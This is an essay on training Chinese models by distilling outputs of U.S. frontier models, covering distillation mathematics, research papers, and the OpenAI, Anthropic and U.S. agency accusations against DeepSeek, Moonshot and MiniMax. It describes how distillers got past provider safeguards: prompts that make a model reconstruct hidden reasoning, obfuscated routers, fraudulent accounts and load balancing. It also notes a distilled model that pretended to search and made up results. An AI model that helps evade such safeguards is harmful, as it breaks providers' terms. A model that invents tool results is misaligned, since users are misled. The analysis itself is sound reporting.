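# Training Chinese AI Models on the Outputs of U.S. Frontier Models, and Enforcing the Terms of Service Against It

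## How one model's answers become another model's training data

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to transfer the abilities of a large, expensive model to a small, cheap one. Often the same company owns both models, and the practice is uncontroversial. But American AI companies, and more recently the U.S. government, have accused Chinese developers of distilling from models whose owners forbid it: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The most official accusation is a joint advisory by three U.S. security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which names six Chinese firms.

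Even that advisory calls distillation a "legitimate and useful technique". China's Ministry of Commerce, quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), describes it as neutral and common, and rejects the accusations as groundless. The two governments more or less agree about the technique but disagree about what Chinese companies did with it and whether anyone has a right to complain. The mechanics matter to that dispute because they determine what a provider could hope to block.

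### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and standard form. Averaging the predictions of many neural networks works better than relying on one, but running all of them for every user takes a lot of computation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who worked at Google, wanted a single small network that behaved like the whole group.

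A network that sorts images into classes computes a score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores *z* into probabilities *q*:

$$q_i(T)=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, normally set to 1. The probabilities of the wrong classes are very informative, and a bare label leaves them out. For example, a good classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of showing a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of showing a carrot.

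But these probabilities can be too small to affect training. Hinton and his co-authors give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. Raising the temperature makes these probabilities larger. At *T* = 20, the same scores give the 3 half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 a little over a third. The student can then learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than like a 7.

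Training then minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big[-\sum_i p_i(T)\log q_i(T)\Big]+\lambda\Big[-\log q_c(1)\Big]$$

Here *p* is the teacher's probabilities, *q* is the student's, and *c* is the correct class. The first bracket is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second is the ordinary penalty for giving the right label a low probability. The Google team got its best results with a small weight λ on this second bracket. Raising the temperature *T* scales the first bracket's effect on the student by roughly 1/*T*², and multiplying by *T*² offsets this.

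On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when the team trained it in the usual way and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. The team then repeated the matching with every 3 removed from the smaller network's training images. This network learned to treat 3s as too unlikely, but after the team corrected one number in it, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape of a 3 only from the small probabilities the large network assigned to "3" on pictures of other digits.

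A language model makes the same kind of choice over and over. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word), picks one, and moves on. So the 2015 method carries over. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DistilQwen2.5*, a paper from Alibaba's cloud division, write the loss as an average over the *L* positions of an answer *y* to a prompt *x*:

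$$D(x,y)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} D\big(p_T(\cdot\mid y_{<n},x)\;\|\;p_S(\cdot\mid y_{<n},x)\big)$$

On the right, *D* is any measure of the distance between the teacher's and the student's probability distributions. The Alibaba team noticed that the ten most likely tokens at each position account for nearly all the probability, so they stored only those ten. They had these probabilities because the teachers at this stage were Alibaba's own Qwen models. Researchers call this method white-box distillation, and it requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a way to align the two models' vocabularies.

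### What an outsider gets

A customer of Claude or GPT has neither. Software reaches these models through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, describe the resulting "black-box" setting: no parameters, no internal states, no probabilities, just words. The standard response is to collect prompts *x* with the teacher's answers *y* and train the student to reproduce the answers token by token:

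$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\log q_\theta(y_n\mid x,\,y_{<n})$$

Developers use this same next-token loss to train a language model on any text. In the 2015 formula, this is equivalent to replacing the teacher's whole distribution with a single token that has probability one, which discards information such as the BMW's slight resemblance to a garbage truck. The formula doesn't include who wrote *y*, so a developer can mix Claude's answers with answers from human experts or its own models, and the training code will treat them all alike.

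An outsider who can collect a model's text but not its probabilities may lose less than one would expect. The Alibaba team trained its students first on text alone and then on probabilities as well. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of instruction-following, the text stage raised the score of the model with 7 billion parameters from 31.43 to 34.78, and the probabilities added only 0.08. For the smallest student, with half a billion parameters, the text stage nearly doubled the score, from 2.46 to 4.72, and the probabilities raised it to 4.89. Most of the gain came from the text stage, which used the kind of data any paying customer can collect, although the comparison is imperfect because the probabilities were added second and came from different teachers.

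Chen and colleagues identify two weaknesses in pure imitation. The student model trains only on good answers, so it doesn't learn which of its own tendencies to avoid. In training it also always continues the teacher's error-free text, but in use it continues its own, so early mistakes lead to later ones. As a remedy, they record the untrained student's answer to each prompt, then train the student to prefer the teacher's answer over its own. This takes no extra queries to the teacher.

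In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student when the network classified its answers as the teacher's. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters became comparable to its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, on one automatic evaluation of chat answers. This is impressive for a model of that size, but GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged the answers, and the evaluation covered everyday chat requests, so the result doesn't show that the small model could do everything GPT-5 could.

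### Five kinds of output

Finished answers are the easiest output to collect. Developers use them for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts paired with good replies. This teaches a model format, tone, how to follow instructions and, in a narrow field, considerable skill. But the answers cover only the prompts that were sent, and the answer to a hard problem may be a single number that doesn't show how to solve it.

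That is why reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, are worth more. The best evidence comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported distilling its own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek trained two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is adjusted according to a score for each attempt. It solved 47.0% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The other copy was trained to imitate text that R1 had generated, and it solved 72.6%. R1 itself solved 79.8%. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was surely not the best anyone could do with that model, but the gap is large, and imitation took far less computing power.

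American providers know this and often hide the reasoning trace or show only a summary. A distiller can try to get around that by asking the model to include its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts, which it attributes to DeepSeek, that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. This reconstructed reasoning may not match how the model actually produced the answer, but it may still be good training material if the steps are sound.

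Agents are models that carry out tasks by using software. The useful output from an agent is a recording of what the screen showed and what the teacher wrote and clicked at each step of a task. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, studied agents that operate a web browser. They began by fine-tuning small models on recordings of successful episodes, which is known to help a lot. The student can learn whole procedures from these recordings, including how to plan, what to note down, and when to go back. But the recordings don't show what to do on pages the teacher never visited, and over dozens of steps small errors lead the student to many such pages.

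Ishmam and Marino also found a problem with having the teacher correct the student's failed attempts. The corrected click was fairly close to what the student might have done anyway, but the reasoning around it was up to ten times as unexpected to the student on the standard measure. Ordinary training puts the most weight on whatever is most unexpected, so it went mostly toward copying the teacher's prose, and the tokens that fixed the mistake made up only a few percent of the loss.

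The solution was to have the teacher find the first wrong step in a failed attempt and rewrite everything from there in the student's own style. Training then gave more weight to the reasoning that bears on the action. Students trained this way scored 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than those trained by other methods, including plain imitation. Because the teacher must read the student's failed attempts, a developer using this method has to keep querying the API after the student exists, and so has more to lose from a ban than one who has already downloaded a file of answers.

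A teacher can also grade. The student makes several attempts at a task, the teacher scores each one against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes the better attempts more likely. In one common method the signal for attempt *i* is its score *R* measured against the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Anthropic says it also saw this use in the same traffic it attributes to DeepSeek. Grades convey the teacher's standard of quality without dictating how the student meets it. They also suit the black-box setting. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) requires feedback that draws on the teacher's text but applies to what the student currently writes, which a fixed set of demonstrations cannot provide.

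But grades can't show a student how to do something it never manages. If all the attempts in a group fail equally, every *R* equals the mean and the signal is zero. A grader can also be fooled. DeepSeek's researchers found that a model judges short, definite answers well but does much worse on long or open-ended writing, where correctness is harder to define.

Newly written tasks are the least obvious kind of output to train on. Reinforcement learning uses up exercises quickly, and a strong model can write more of them. Anthropic says distillers sought tens of thousands of unique tasks for this purpose. The student model may never be trained on the teacher's solutions, in which case it learns from its own attempts at the tasks. The tasks are of little use unless the developer also has a reliable way to check the results, such as a known answer or a program that runs the student's code.

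### From prompt to student: the Shanghai project

Companies rarely publish this process in full, but Huang, Zou and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described most of it in *O1 Replication Journey* in November 2024. OpenAI had announced o1, its first reasoning model, two months earlier, and laboratories in China and elsewhere were hurrying to match it. Huang and colleagues argued that many of these laboratories were distilling o1 without disclosing it, and set out to show how little that required.

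The team started with olympiad-level mathematics problems and removed those that relied on images, lacked a labelled answer or required a proof. The rest had numerical answers, which a program can check. The team used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite the existing solutions as longer, step-by-step ones in a standard format. It fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter mathematical version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on these rewritten solutions so that the model would write at length, then fine-tuned it again on solutions obtained from OpenAI's reasoning model.

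Because o1 showed only a summary of its reasoning, the team got those solutions by prompting the model to expand the summary into a full chain of reasoning, as *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) explains.

The student solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, against 12 for o1-preview, the version of o1 then available. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it scored 87.2% against o1-preview's 85.5%. The paper's subtitle refers to surpassing o1-preview, which the student did on AIME by only one problem. But its teacher was o1-mini, a smaller model that was better at mathematics and solved 21 of the AIME problems, eight more than the student.

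The bilingual data set came from a second experiment, which used a different student model to test whether habits learned on mathematics would carry over to other subjects. The team selected about 5,000 distilled solutions in which the model had reviewed and corrected its own work. It used GPT-4o mini to translate them into Chinese, producing 10,750 prompt-and-answer pairs across the two languages. The team then fine-tuned the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on these pairs and compared the result with the original model.

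| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flames | safety | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| DiaSafety | safety | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| WildSafety | safety | 92.0 | 86.5 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10.58 | 10.41 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | short factual questions | 47.08 | 45.76 |
| ChineseFactEval, general | short factual questions | 69.08 | 62.65 |
| ChineseFactEval, sycophancy | resisting a false premise | 89.70 | 92.65 |
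| Auto-J questions | quality of general answers | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| LIMA questions | quality of general answers | 77.2 | 87.2 |

Three human experts compared answers to 100 questions and found that the student model had improved at planning and at structuring its answers. It also got slightly better at noticing false premises. It learned no new facts and got somewhat worse at factual questions, partly because its longer reasoning led it to pretend to use a search engine and make up the results. Its overall safety score fell slightly, from 94.3% to 93.0%, which Huang and colleagues attribute to training data that contained nothing about safety.

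Five thousand answers is also a small enough number that a single research group could plausibly collect them without its traffic looking unusual. Once it has them, it can reuse them to train any number of student models.

Huang and colleagues were uneasy about their own success. They argue that a student model trained this way can never truly surpass its teacher, and that laboratories that rely on the shortcut will stop learning how to make advances themselves. The loss of research skills seems to me a fair worry, but the limit on performance applies only to models trained by imitation alone.

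After training a student model on a teacher's answers, a developer can add reinforcement learning, which scores the student's answers by how well they do the task rather than how closely they match the teacher's. DeepSeek's researchers skipped this stage when they trained students on R1's outputs, but expected it would substantially improve the students' performance.

### What Reuters found in the Chinese record

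The Shanghai paper is one of more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents, company disclosures and job advertisements, that Reuters reviewed for a November 2026 investigation (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Reuters concluded that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because the answer to one expensive query can be reused. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers were also using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

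These are documents that people chose to publish or had to file. They show that the practice is common and that many researchers see no reason to hide it, but they can't show how much output any company took, or how. The government documents among them encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but do not call for distilling American models.

Alibaba's *DistilQwen2.5* paper describes how this works in industry. The team used Alibaba's own Qwen-max as the teacher for Chinese text and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o for other languages. A controlling program passed the material through a series of steps carried out by models. One step generated new prompts of the same type, so a request for an overview of Newton's First Law might lead to a question about Kepler's Third Law. Another reworded prompts and encouraged step-by-step answers for mathematics, logic and code. Others checked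 the facts and kept the examples that seemed most useful for a small student model.

All four student models, from half a billion to 7 billion parameters, improved on the original Qwen models, and the smallest gained proportionally more than the largest. The published scores don't separate OpenAI's contribution from Qwen-max's. Separating them is even harder because the starting data included a cleaned version of Alpaca, a public data set that other researchers had derived from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alibaba therefore got some American model output as a free download, without needing an OpenAI account.

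In February 2026 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o as a teacher for a small model that would organise a team of AI agents to solve programming problems (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AgentConductor*). They asked GPT-4o to write plans specifying which agents should take part and which should read whose work. A program rejected plans that were wrongly formatted, duplicated or of unsuitable size. The researchers then collected revised plans for cases where a first attempt had failed, and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on the resulting 4,500 examples.

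The team then trained the small model with reinforcement learning, scoring it by checking its plans and running the resulting code, without grades from GPT-4o. They also tested each stage alone. With only fine-tuning, 56.5% of the model's plans were valid, and the agents solved 29.8% of the problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises. With both stages, every plan was valid and the agents solved 58.8%. With only reinforcement learning, 15% of the plans were valid, too few for the system to make progress. Imitating GPT-4o's plans therefore got the system about half of its final score, and the reinforcement learning that supplied the rest depended on that first stage.

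### Permission

These projects are mathematically the same as distillation that everyone accepts. Anthropic notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. DeepSeek also distilled R1, generating 800,000 samples and using them to fine-tune six models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters. Even the smallest of the six, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the problems on the AIME, a mathematics competition, against 16.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.3% for GPT-4o, neither of which was a reasoning model. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets others distil it too.

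China's commerce ministry cites this openness in accusing Washington of a double standard. According to Xinhua, a spokesperson said that Chinese open models are available to American companies and that some of those companies have disclosed distilling them. The ministry is right that Americans use the technique too. American researchers also publish work that uses closed models as teachers. Chi's team at Microsoft and Chen's team, which included researchers at Clemson University and LinkedIn, both trained Qwen students on GPT-5-Chat's outputs. The argument is weaker as an answer to the American companies, because a laboratory that releases a model under a permissive licence has agreed to the copying, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not.

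OpenAI's terms of service restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict doing so without permission. Anthropic also has a regional rule under which it does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A user can break one rule without breaking the other. An office worker in Beijing who tidies a spreadsheet with Claude through an unauthorised reseller breaks only the regional rule, while a California start-up that uses a valid account to build a rival chatbot from Claude's answers breaks only the training rule. The campaigns that the U.S. agencies describe would break both. Unauthorised distillation, which the agencies call "malicious" and Anthropic calls "illicit", is distillation that breaches the terms of the teacher's provider. AsiaOne notes that distillation itself is not illegal, and the legal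 effect of breaching the terms is a separate question. In a footnote on the first page of their paper, Huang and colleagues in Shanghai cite OpenAI's terms, describe their distillation of o1 as strictly for research, and add that they will not disclose it in full.

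## DeepSeek and OpenAI: the first public accusation

In the autumn of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw a group extract a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. They believed the people involved might have links to DeepSeek, which released R1 a few months later. Microsoft notified OpenAI, in which it was the largest investor. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) made the finding public on 29 January 2025, citing sources who asked for anonymity because the matter was confidential.

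The sources said only that the activity could violate OpenAI's terms of service or be an attempt by the group to get around limits on how much data it could obtain. Large flows of data can also have innocent explanations, since a laboratory that wants to compare its own model with a rival's has to send the rival's model many test questions. Even if DeepSeek's people were responsible, the flow alone doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the answers.

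By the time the story came out, R1 had made the question urgent. DeepSeek had released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, anyone could download it, and DeepSeek appeared to have built it for a fraction of what American companies spent. On Monday 27 January, AI-related technology stocks lost almost $1 trillion.

The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models. He gave no details. OpenAI, which had the records, was more careful, saying it was reviewing "indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models and would share more as it learned it. It also said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks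 intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*.

### What OpenAI told Congress

In 2025, OpenAI gave details of its accusation to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the House China committee). It said DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. It also said R1's reasoning contained structures and phrase patterns that resembled those of OpenAI's models.

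The resemblance is weaker evidence than the conduct, because a resemblance can have several causes. Outsiders also can't easily assess it, because they can't see o1's full reasoning to compare it with R1's.

A longer memo followed on 12 February 2026. OpenAI wrote that it had observed "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" getting around its access restrictions and reaching its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. These routers are services that forward requests to a model, which lets a customer hide where the requests come from. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes a passage in which OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had also developed code to collect outputs for distillation automatically. OpenAI said the attempts were "ongoing", used new methods, and were aimed at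 other American laboratories too, according to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models*.

These statements describe how people got access, but not how many accounts they used, how much text they collected or which model it was used to train. They also don't explain how OpenAI matched an account to a DeepSeek employee when a router was hiding its origin. OpenAI may have good reason to keep its method private, since a distiller who knew it could avoid detection. But readers then have to take the company's word for it, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in an explanation of R1 that gives its own models some of the credit.

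Helen Toner runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she says there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. She calls Anthropic's disclosure, published in the same month as OpenAI's memo, the most detailed from any leading American company.

Politicians were again more certain than OpenAI. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, said Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

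### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek had already responded in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Its researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on the web, and so had taken in any AI-generated text already there.

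The method described in *DeepSeek-R1* makes the denial plausible. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, which had learned only to continue text, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. A program scored 16 attempts at each question by whether they reached the correct answer and followed the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches. If the account is accurate, R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and error, without needing o1's solutions.

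R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of examples of reasoning in a more conversational style. If DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, these examples are an obvious place for it to have used them. It wouldn't have needed many, since the Shanghai researchers changed a large model's habits with about 5,000. DeepSeek's statement to the referees rules this out, but outsiders can't check it because DeepSeek did not publish the training data with the paper. A commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, which its author discusses in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, criticizes the paper for this lack of transparency.

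The denial is also narrower than the accusation, because it covers only copied reasoning examples. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek used its models as graders and filters. According to DeepSeek's paper, the team used V3 to grade helpfulness. V3 compared two answers to the same question four times, in random order, and the team kept the pairs in which one answer was clearly better. It then trained a scoring model on the resulting 66,000 pairs. That would leave little for an OpenAI grader to do at this stage. But DeepSeek also trained R1 on non-reasoning examples from V3's fine-tuning, and its statement to the referees doesn't cover how it made them.

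Some Americans have read the R1 paper as close to a confession. In written testimony to the House China committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood cited it as describing how DeepSeek "used external data" to improve R1. But using external data isn't necessarily unauthorised distillation. The questions behind those 66,000 pairs, for example, came from public data sets and from users who had agreed to share them.

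### How OpenAI's text gets in without a campaign

DeepSeek has acknowledged that V3-Base may have acquired knowledge from other powerful models through web pages in its training data. It said that the model had trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote for use in training. But it had noticed that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", according to a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*.

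This is plausible. When V3 appeared, ChatGPT had been public for two years, and its users had posted its answers on forums, blogs and question-and-answer sites. Web crawlers copy these answers along with everything else, and filters that remove badly written pages tend to keep them because ChatGPT writes fluently. The developer then trains on ChatGPT's answers without having dealt with OpenAI.

A developer could absorb a great deal of ChatGPT's writing by accident. V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If, for illustration, one token in ten thousand came from an OpenAI model, that would be about 1.5 billion tokens. The NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" in total from American models. With that much accidental exposure, it would be hard to tell from a model's style whether its developer had also trained on ChatGPT's outputs deliberately.

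Accidental copying can't explain everything, though. The ChatGPT text on the web is mostly finished answers on every subject, which could teach a model facts, tone and favourite phrases. It is a poor source of o1's reasoning, because OpenAI kept that reasoning hidden and o1 had been available for only about three months when DeepSeek released V3. So the web is a better explanation for R1 sounding like ChatGPT than for R1 reasoning like o1. It also can't explain the traffic that Microsoft saw in OpenAI's API, and a company could easily take in OpenAI's text from both the web and the API.

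According to GMT8 Press, DeepSeek also said it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of V3-Base's initial training, when developers often favour their best data. The word "intentionally" is reasonable for a company that collects trillions of tokens of text, but it also means that finding OpenAI's answers in the data would not prove the statement false.

### The dates in the U.S. advisory

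The U.S. government made its fullest public case against DeepSeek in the September 2026 advisory. The agencies allege an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for DeepSeek's models, "including R1, released in early 2025". They say the company distilled from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The capabilities they list include legal work, creative writing, answering questions, coaching and acting as an agent.

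The American companies announced their releases publicly, so readers can check the list against the release dates. The table leaves out two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because OpenAI never released models with exactly those names. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 mini or nano, from April 2025.

| Released | American models on the list | DeepSeek's versions of V3 and R1 |
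|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | |
| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| March 2025 | | V3-0324 |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | R1-0528 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
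| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

The original R1 could have learned from GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini, but at least eight of the twelve models on the list came out after R1. The list also leaves out o1, the model R1 most resembled and the focus of the original suspicion. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have helped DeepSeek grade answers or write ordinary examples, but neither was a reasoning model. On its face, then, the entry doesn't support the January 2025 claim that R1 owed its reasoning to OpenAI.

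Perhaps the agencies use "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. DeepSeek kept updating both, which makes the timing more plausible. V3-0324 came out a month after Claude 3.7, so training on Claude's outputs was possible, though there was little time. However, *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) names DeepSeek's own R1 as the source of V3-0324's reasoning training. R1-0528, released on 28 May, fits better with the two Gemini previews, which were available in April. Some developers suspected at the time that the updated R1 had drawn on Gemini, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute that dates the update to June.

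Only models in the V3 family came out late enough to have possibly learned from the newest models on the list. DeepSeek released V3.1 two weeks after GPT-5 came out, which left very little time to collect GPT-5's answers, train on them and test the result. It released V3.2-Exp on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final V3.2, released in December 2025, is therefore the only version in the table that could plausibly have learned from every model on the list.

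But even on this reading, the agencies' dates don't fit their list of models. Nobody outside Anthropic and its early testers could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, because Anthropic hadn't released it yet. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 weren't released until August, so they don't fit either, unless August counts as the middle of the year. Either the campaign continued until at least the autumn, or some of the models don't belong on the list.

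Someone probably combined observations from different periods and attached the wrong end date, or named only DeepSeek's two best-known models when the data went into several. Elsewhere, the agencies describe the campaign as continuing "since at least late 2024" and give no end date. The mistake isn't proof that they invented the campaign, but readers can't use the entry to work out which American model's outputs were used to train which Chinese model, and the agencies published no records that would let anyone correct it.

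### What $5.6 million paid for

The agencies also call DeepSeek's "publicly quoted training costs of $5.6M" misleading, because the figure leaves out "the true cost of the data" obtained by distillation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the figure by multiplying the hours DeepSeek's chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, in a cluster of 2,048.

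| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's researchers say just below the calculation that it covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and trial runs "on architectures, algorithms, or data". The calculation also uses a rental price, not the price of buying a cluster, and the table has no line for salaries. The agencies are right that the table omits the cost of distilled data, but it omits the cost of all other data too. DeepSeek never presented the figure as the price of building a laboratory.

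*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares V3's $5.6 million training cost with an estimated $50–100 million for GPT-4. Just Security gives roughly $6 million as the reported cost of R1, although that figure is for V3. DeepSeek later put R1's own training at $294,000, in addition to the cost of V3-Base. At $2 an hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, almost thirty times the 5,000 the table lists for V3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says V3 learned its reasoning from an earlier, internal model in the R1 series. The 5,000 hours probably don't include training that earlier model, so V3's reported cost seems to leave out a distillation expense that is unrelated to OpenAI.

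If the agencies mean that the V3 figure leaves out what DeepSeek paid for the American models' outputs, adding that cost would barely change the total. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens of GPT-4o's output and $60 for a million of o1's. A billion tokens would therefore have cost $10,000 from GPT-4o or $60,000 from o1, plus the cost of the prompts. Even ten billion tokens from o1 would have cost $600,000, about a tenth of the V3 figure.

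The agencies may instead mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself, or what OpenAI spent to build a model that could produce it. Either sum could be far larger. It is reasonable to complain that DeepSeek benefited from research others paid for, and OpenAI made roughly that complaint when it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. But the agencies gave no figure for either sum, and a company's accounts of its own chip-hours would not normally include them.

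### What remains unpublished

The only undisputed part of the case is that text from OpenAI's models got into V3-Base through the web, which DeepSeek concedes. It is also hard to doubt that OpenAI and Microsoft saw suspicious traffic, since they banned accounts over it. But only OpenAI and DeepSeek hold the evidence needed to show whether outputs from those accounts were used to train R1. OpenAI could publish the dates, volumes and some of the prompts from the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek. DeepSeek could let an independent reviewer examine the few thousand examples it used to begin training R1. Either would be much more informative than another comparison of the two models' prose.

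OpenAI's memo is better evidence about enforcement, because on that subject the company was reporting against its own interest. Its terms forbade this use of its models, and it had been banning suspected distillers since at least January 2025. A year later, by its own account, people at DeepSeek were still accessing the models through intermediaries that hid their users' identities.

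## Anthropic's evidence against three laboratories, February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one prompt and the answer to it. In its memo to Congress eleven days earlier, OpenAI had not said how much text DeepSeek had taken.

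| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning; grades for other answers; politically safe versions of sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; agents that operate a computer; computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding; using and coordinating tools |

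MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the traffic and DeepSeek for under 1%, but DeepSeek's requests were the most unusual. In some, it asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from those topics. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning in a later phase of its campaign.

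### Recognising a campaign

Most of the prompts would have looked harmless if read one at a time. Anthropic gave an approximate example, an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning", which any business might send. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

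Looking at individual accounts wouldn't have helped much either. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which a programmer using Claude as a coding agent could reach in a few days. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic also found accounts that sent synchronised traffic, followed identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, spreading requests over many accounts so that more get through and no single account stands out.

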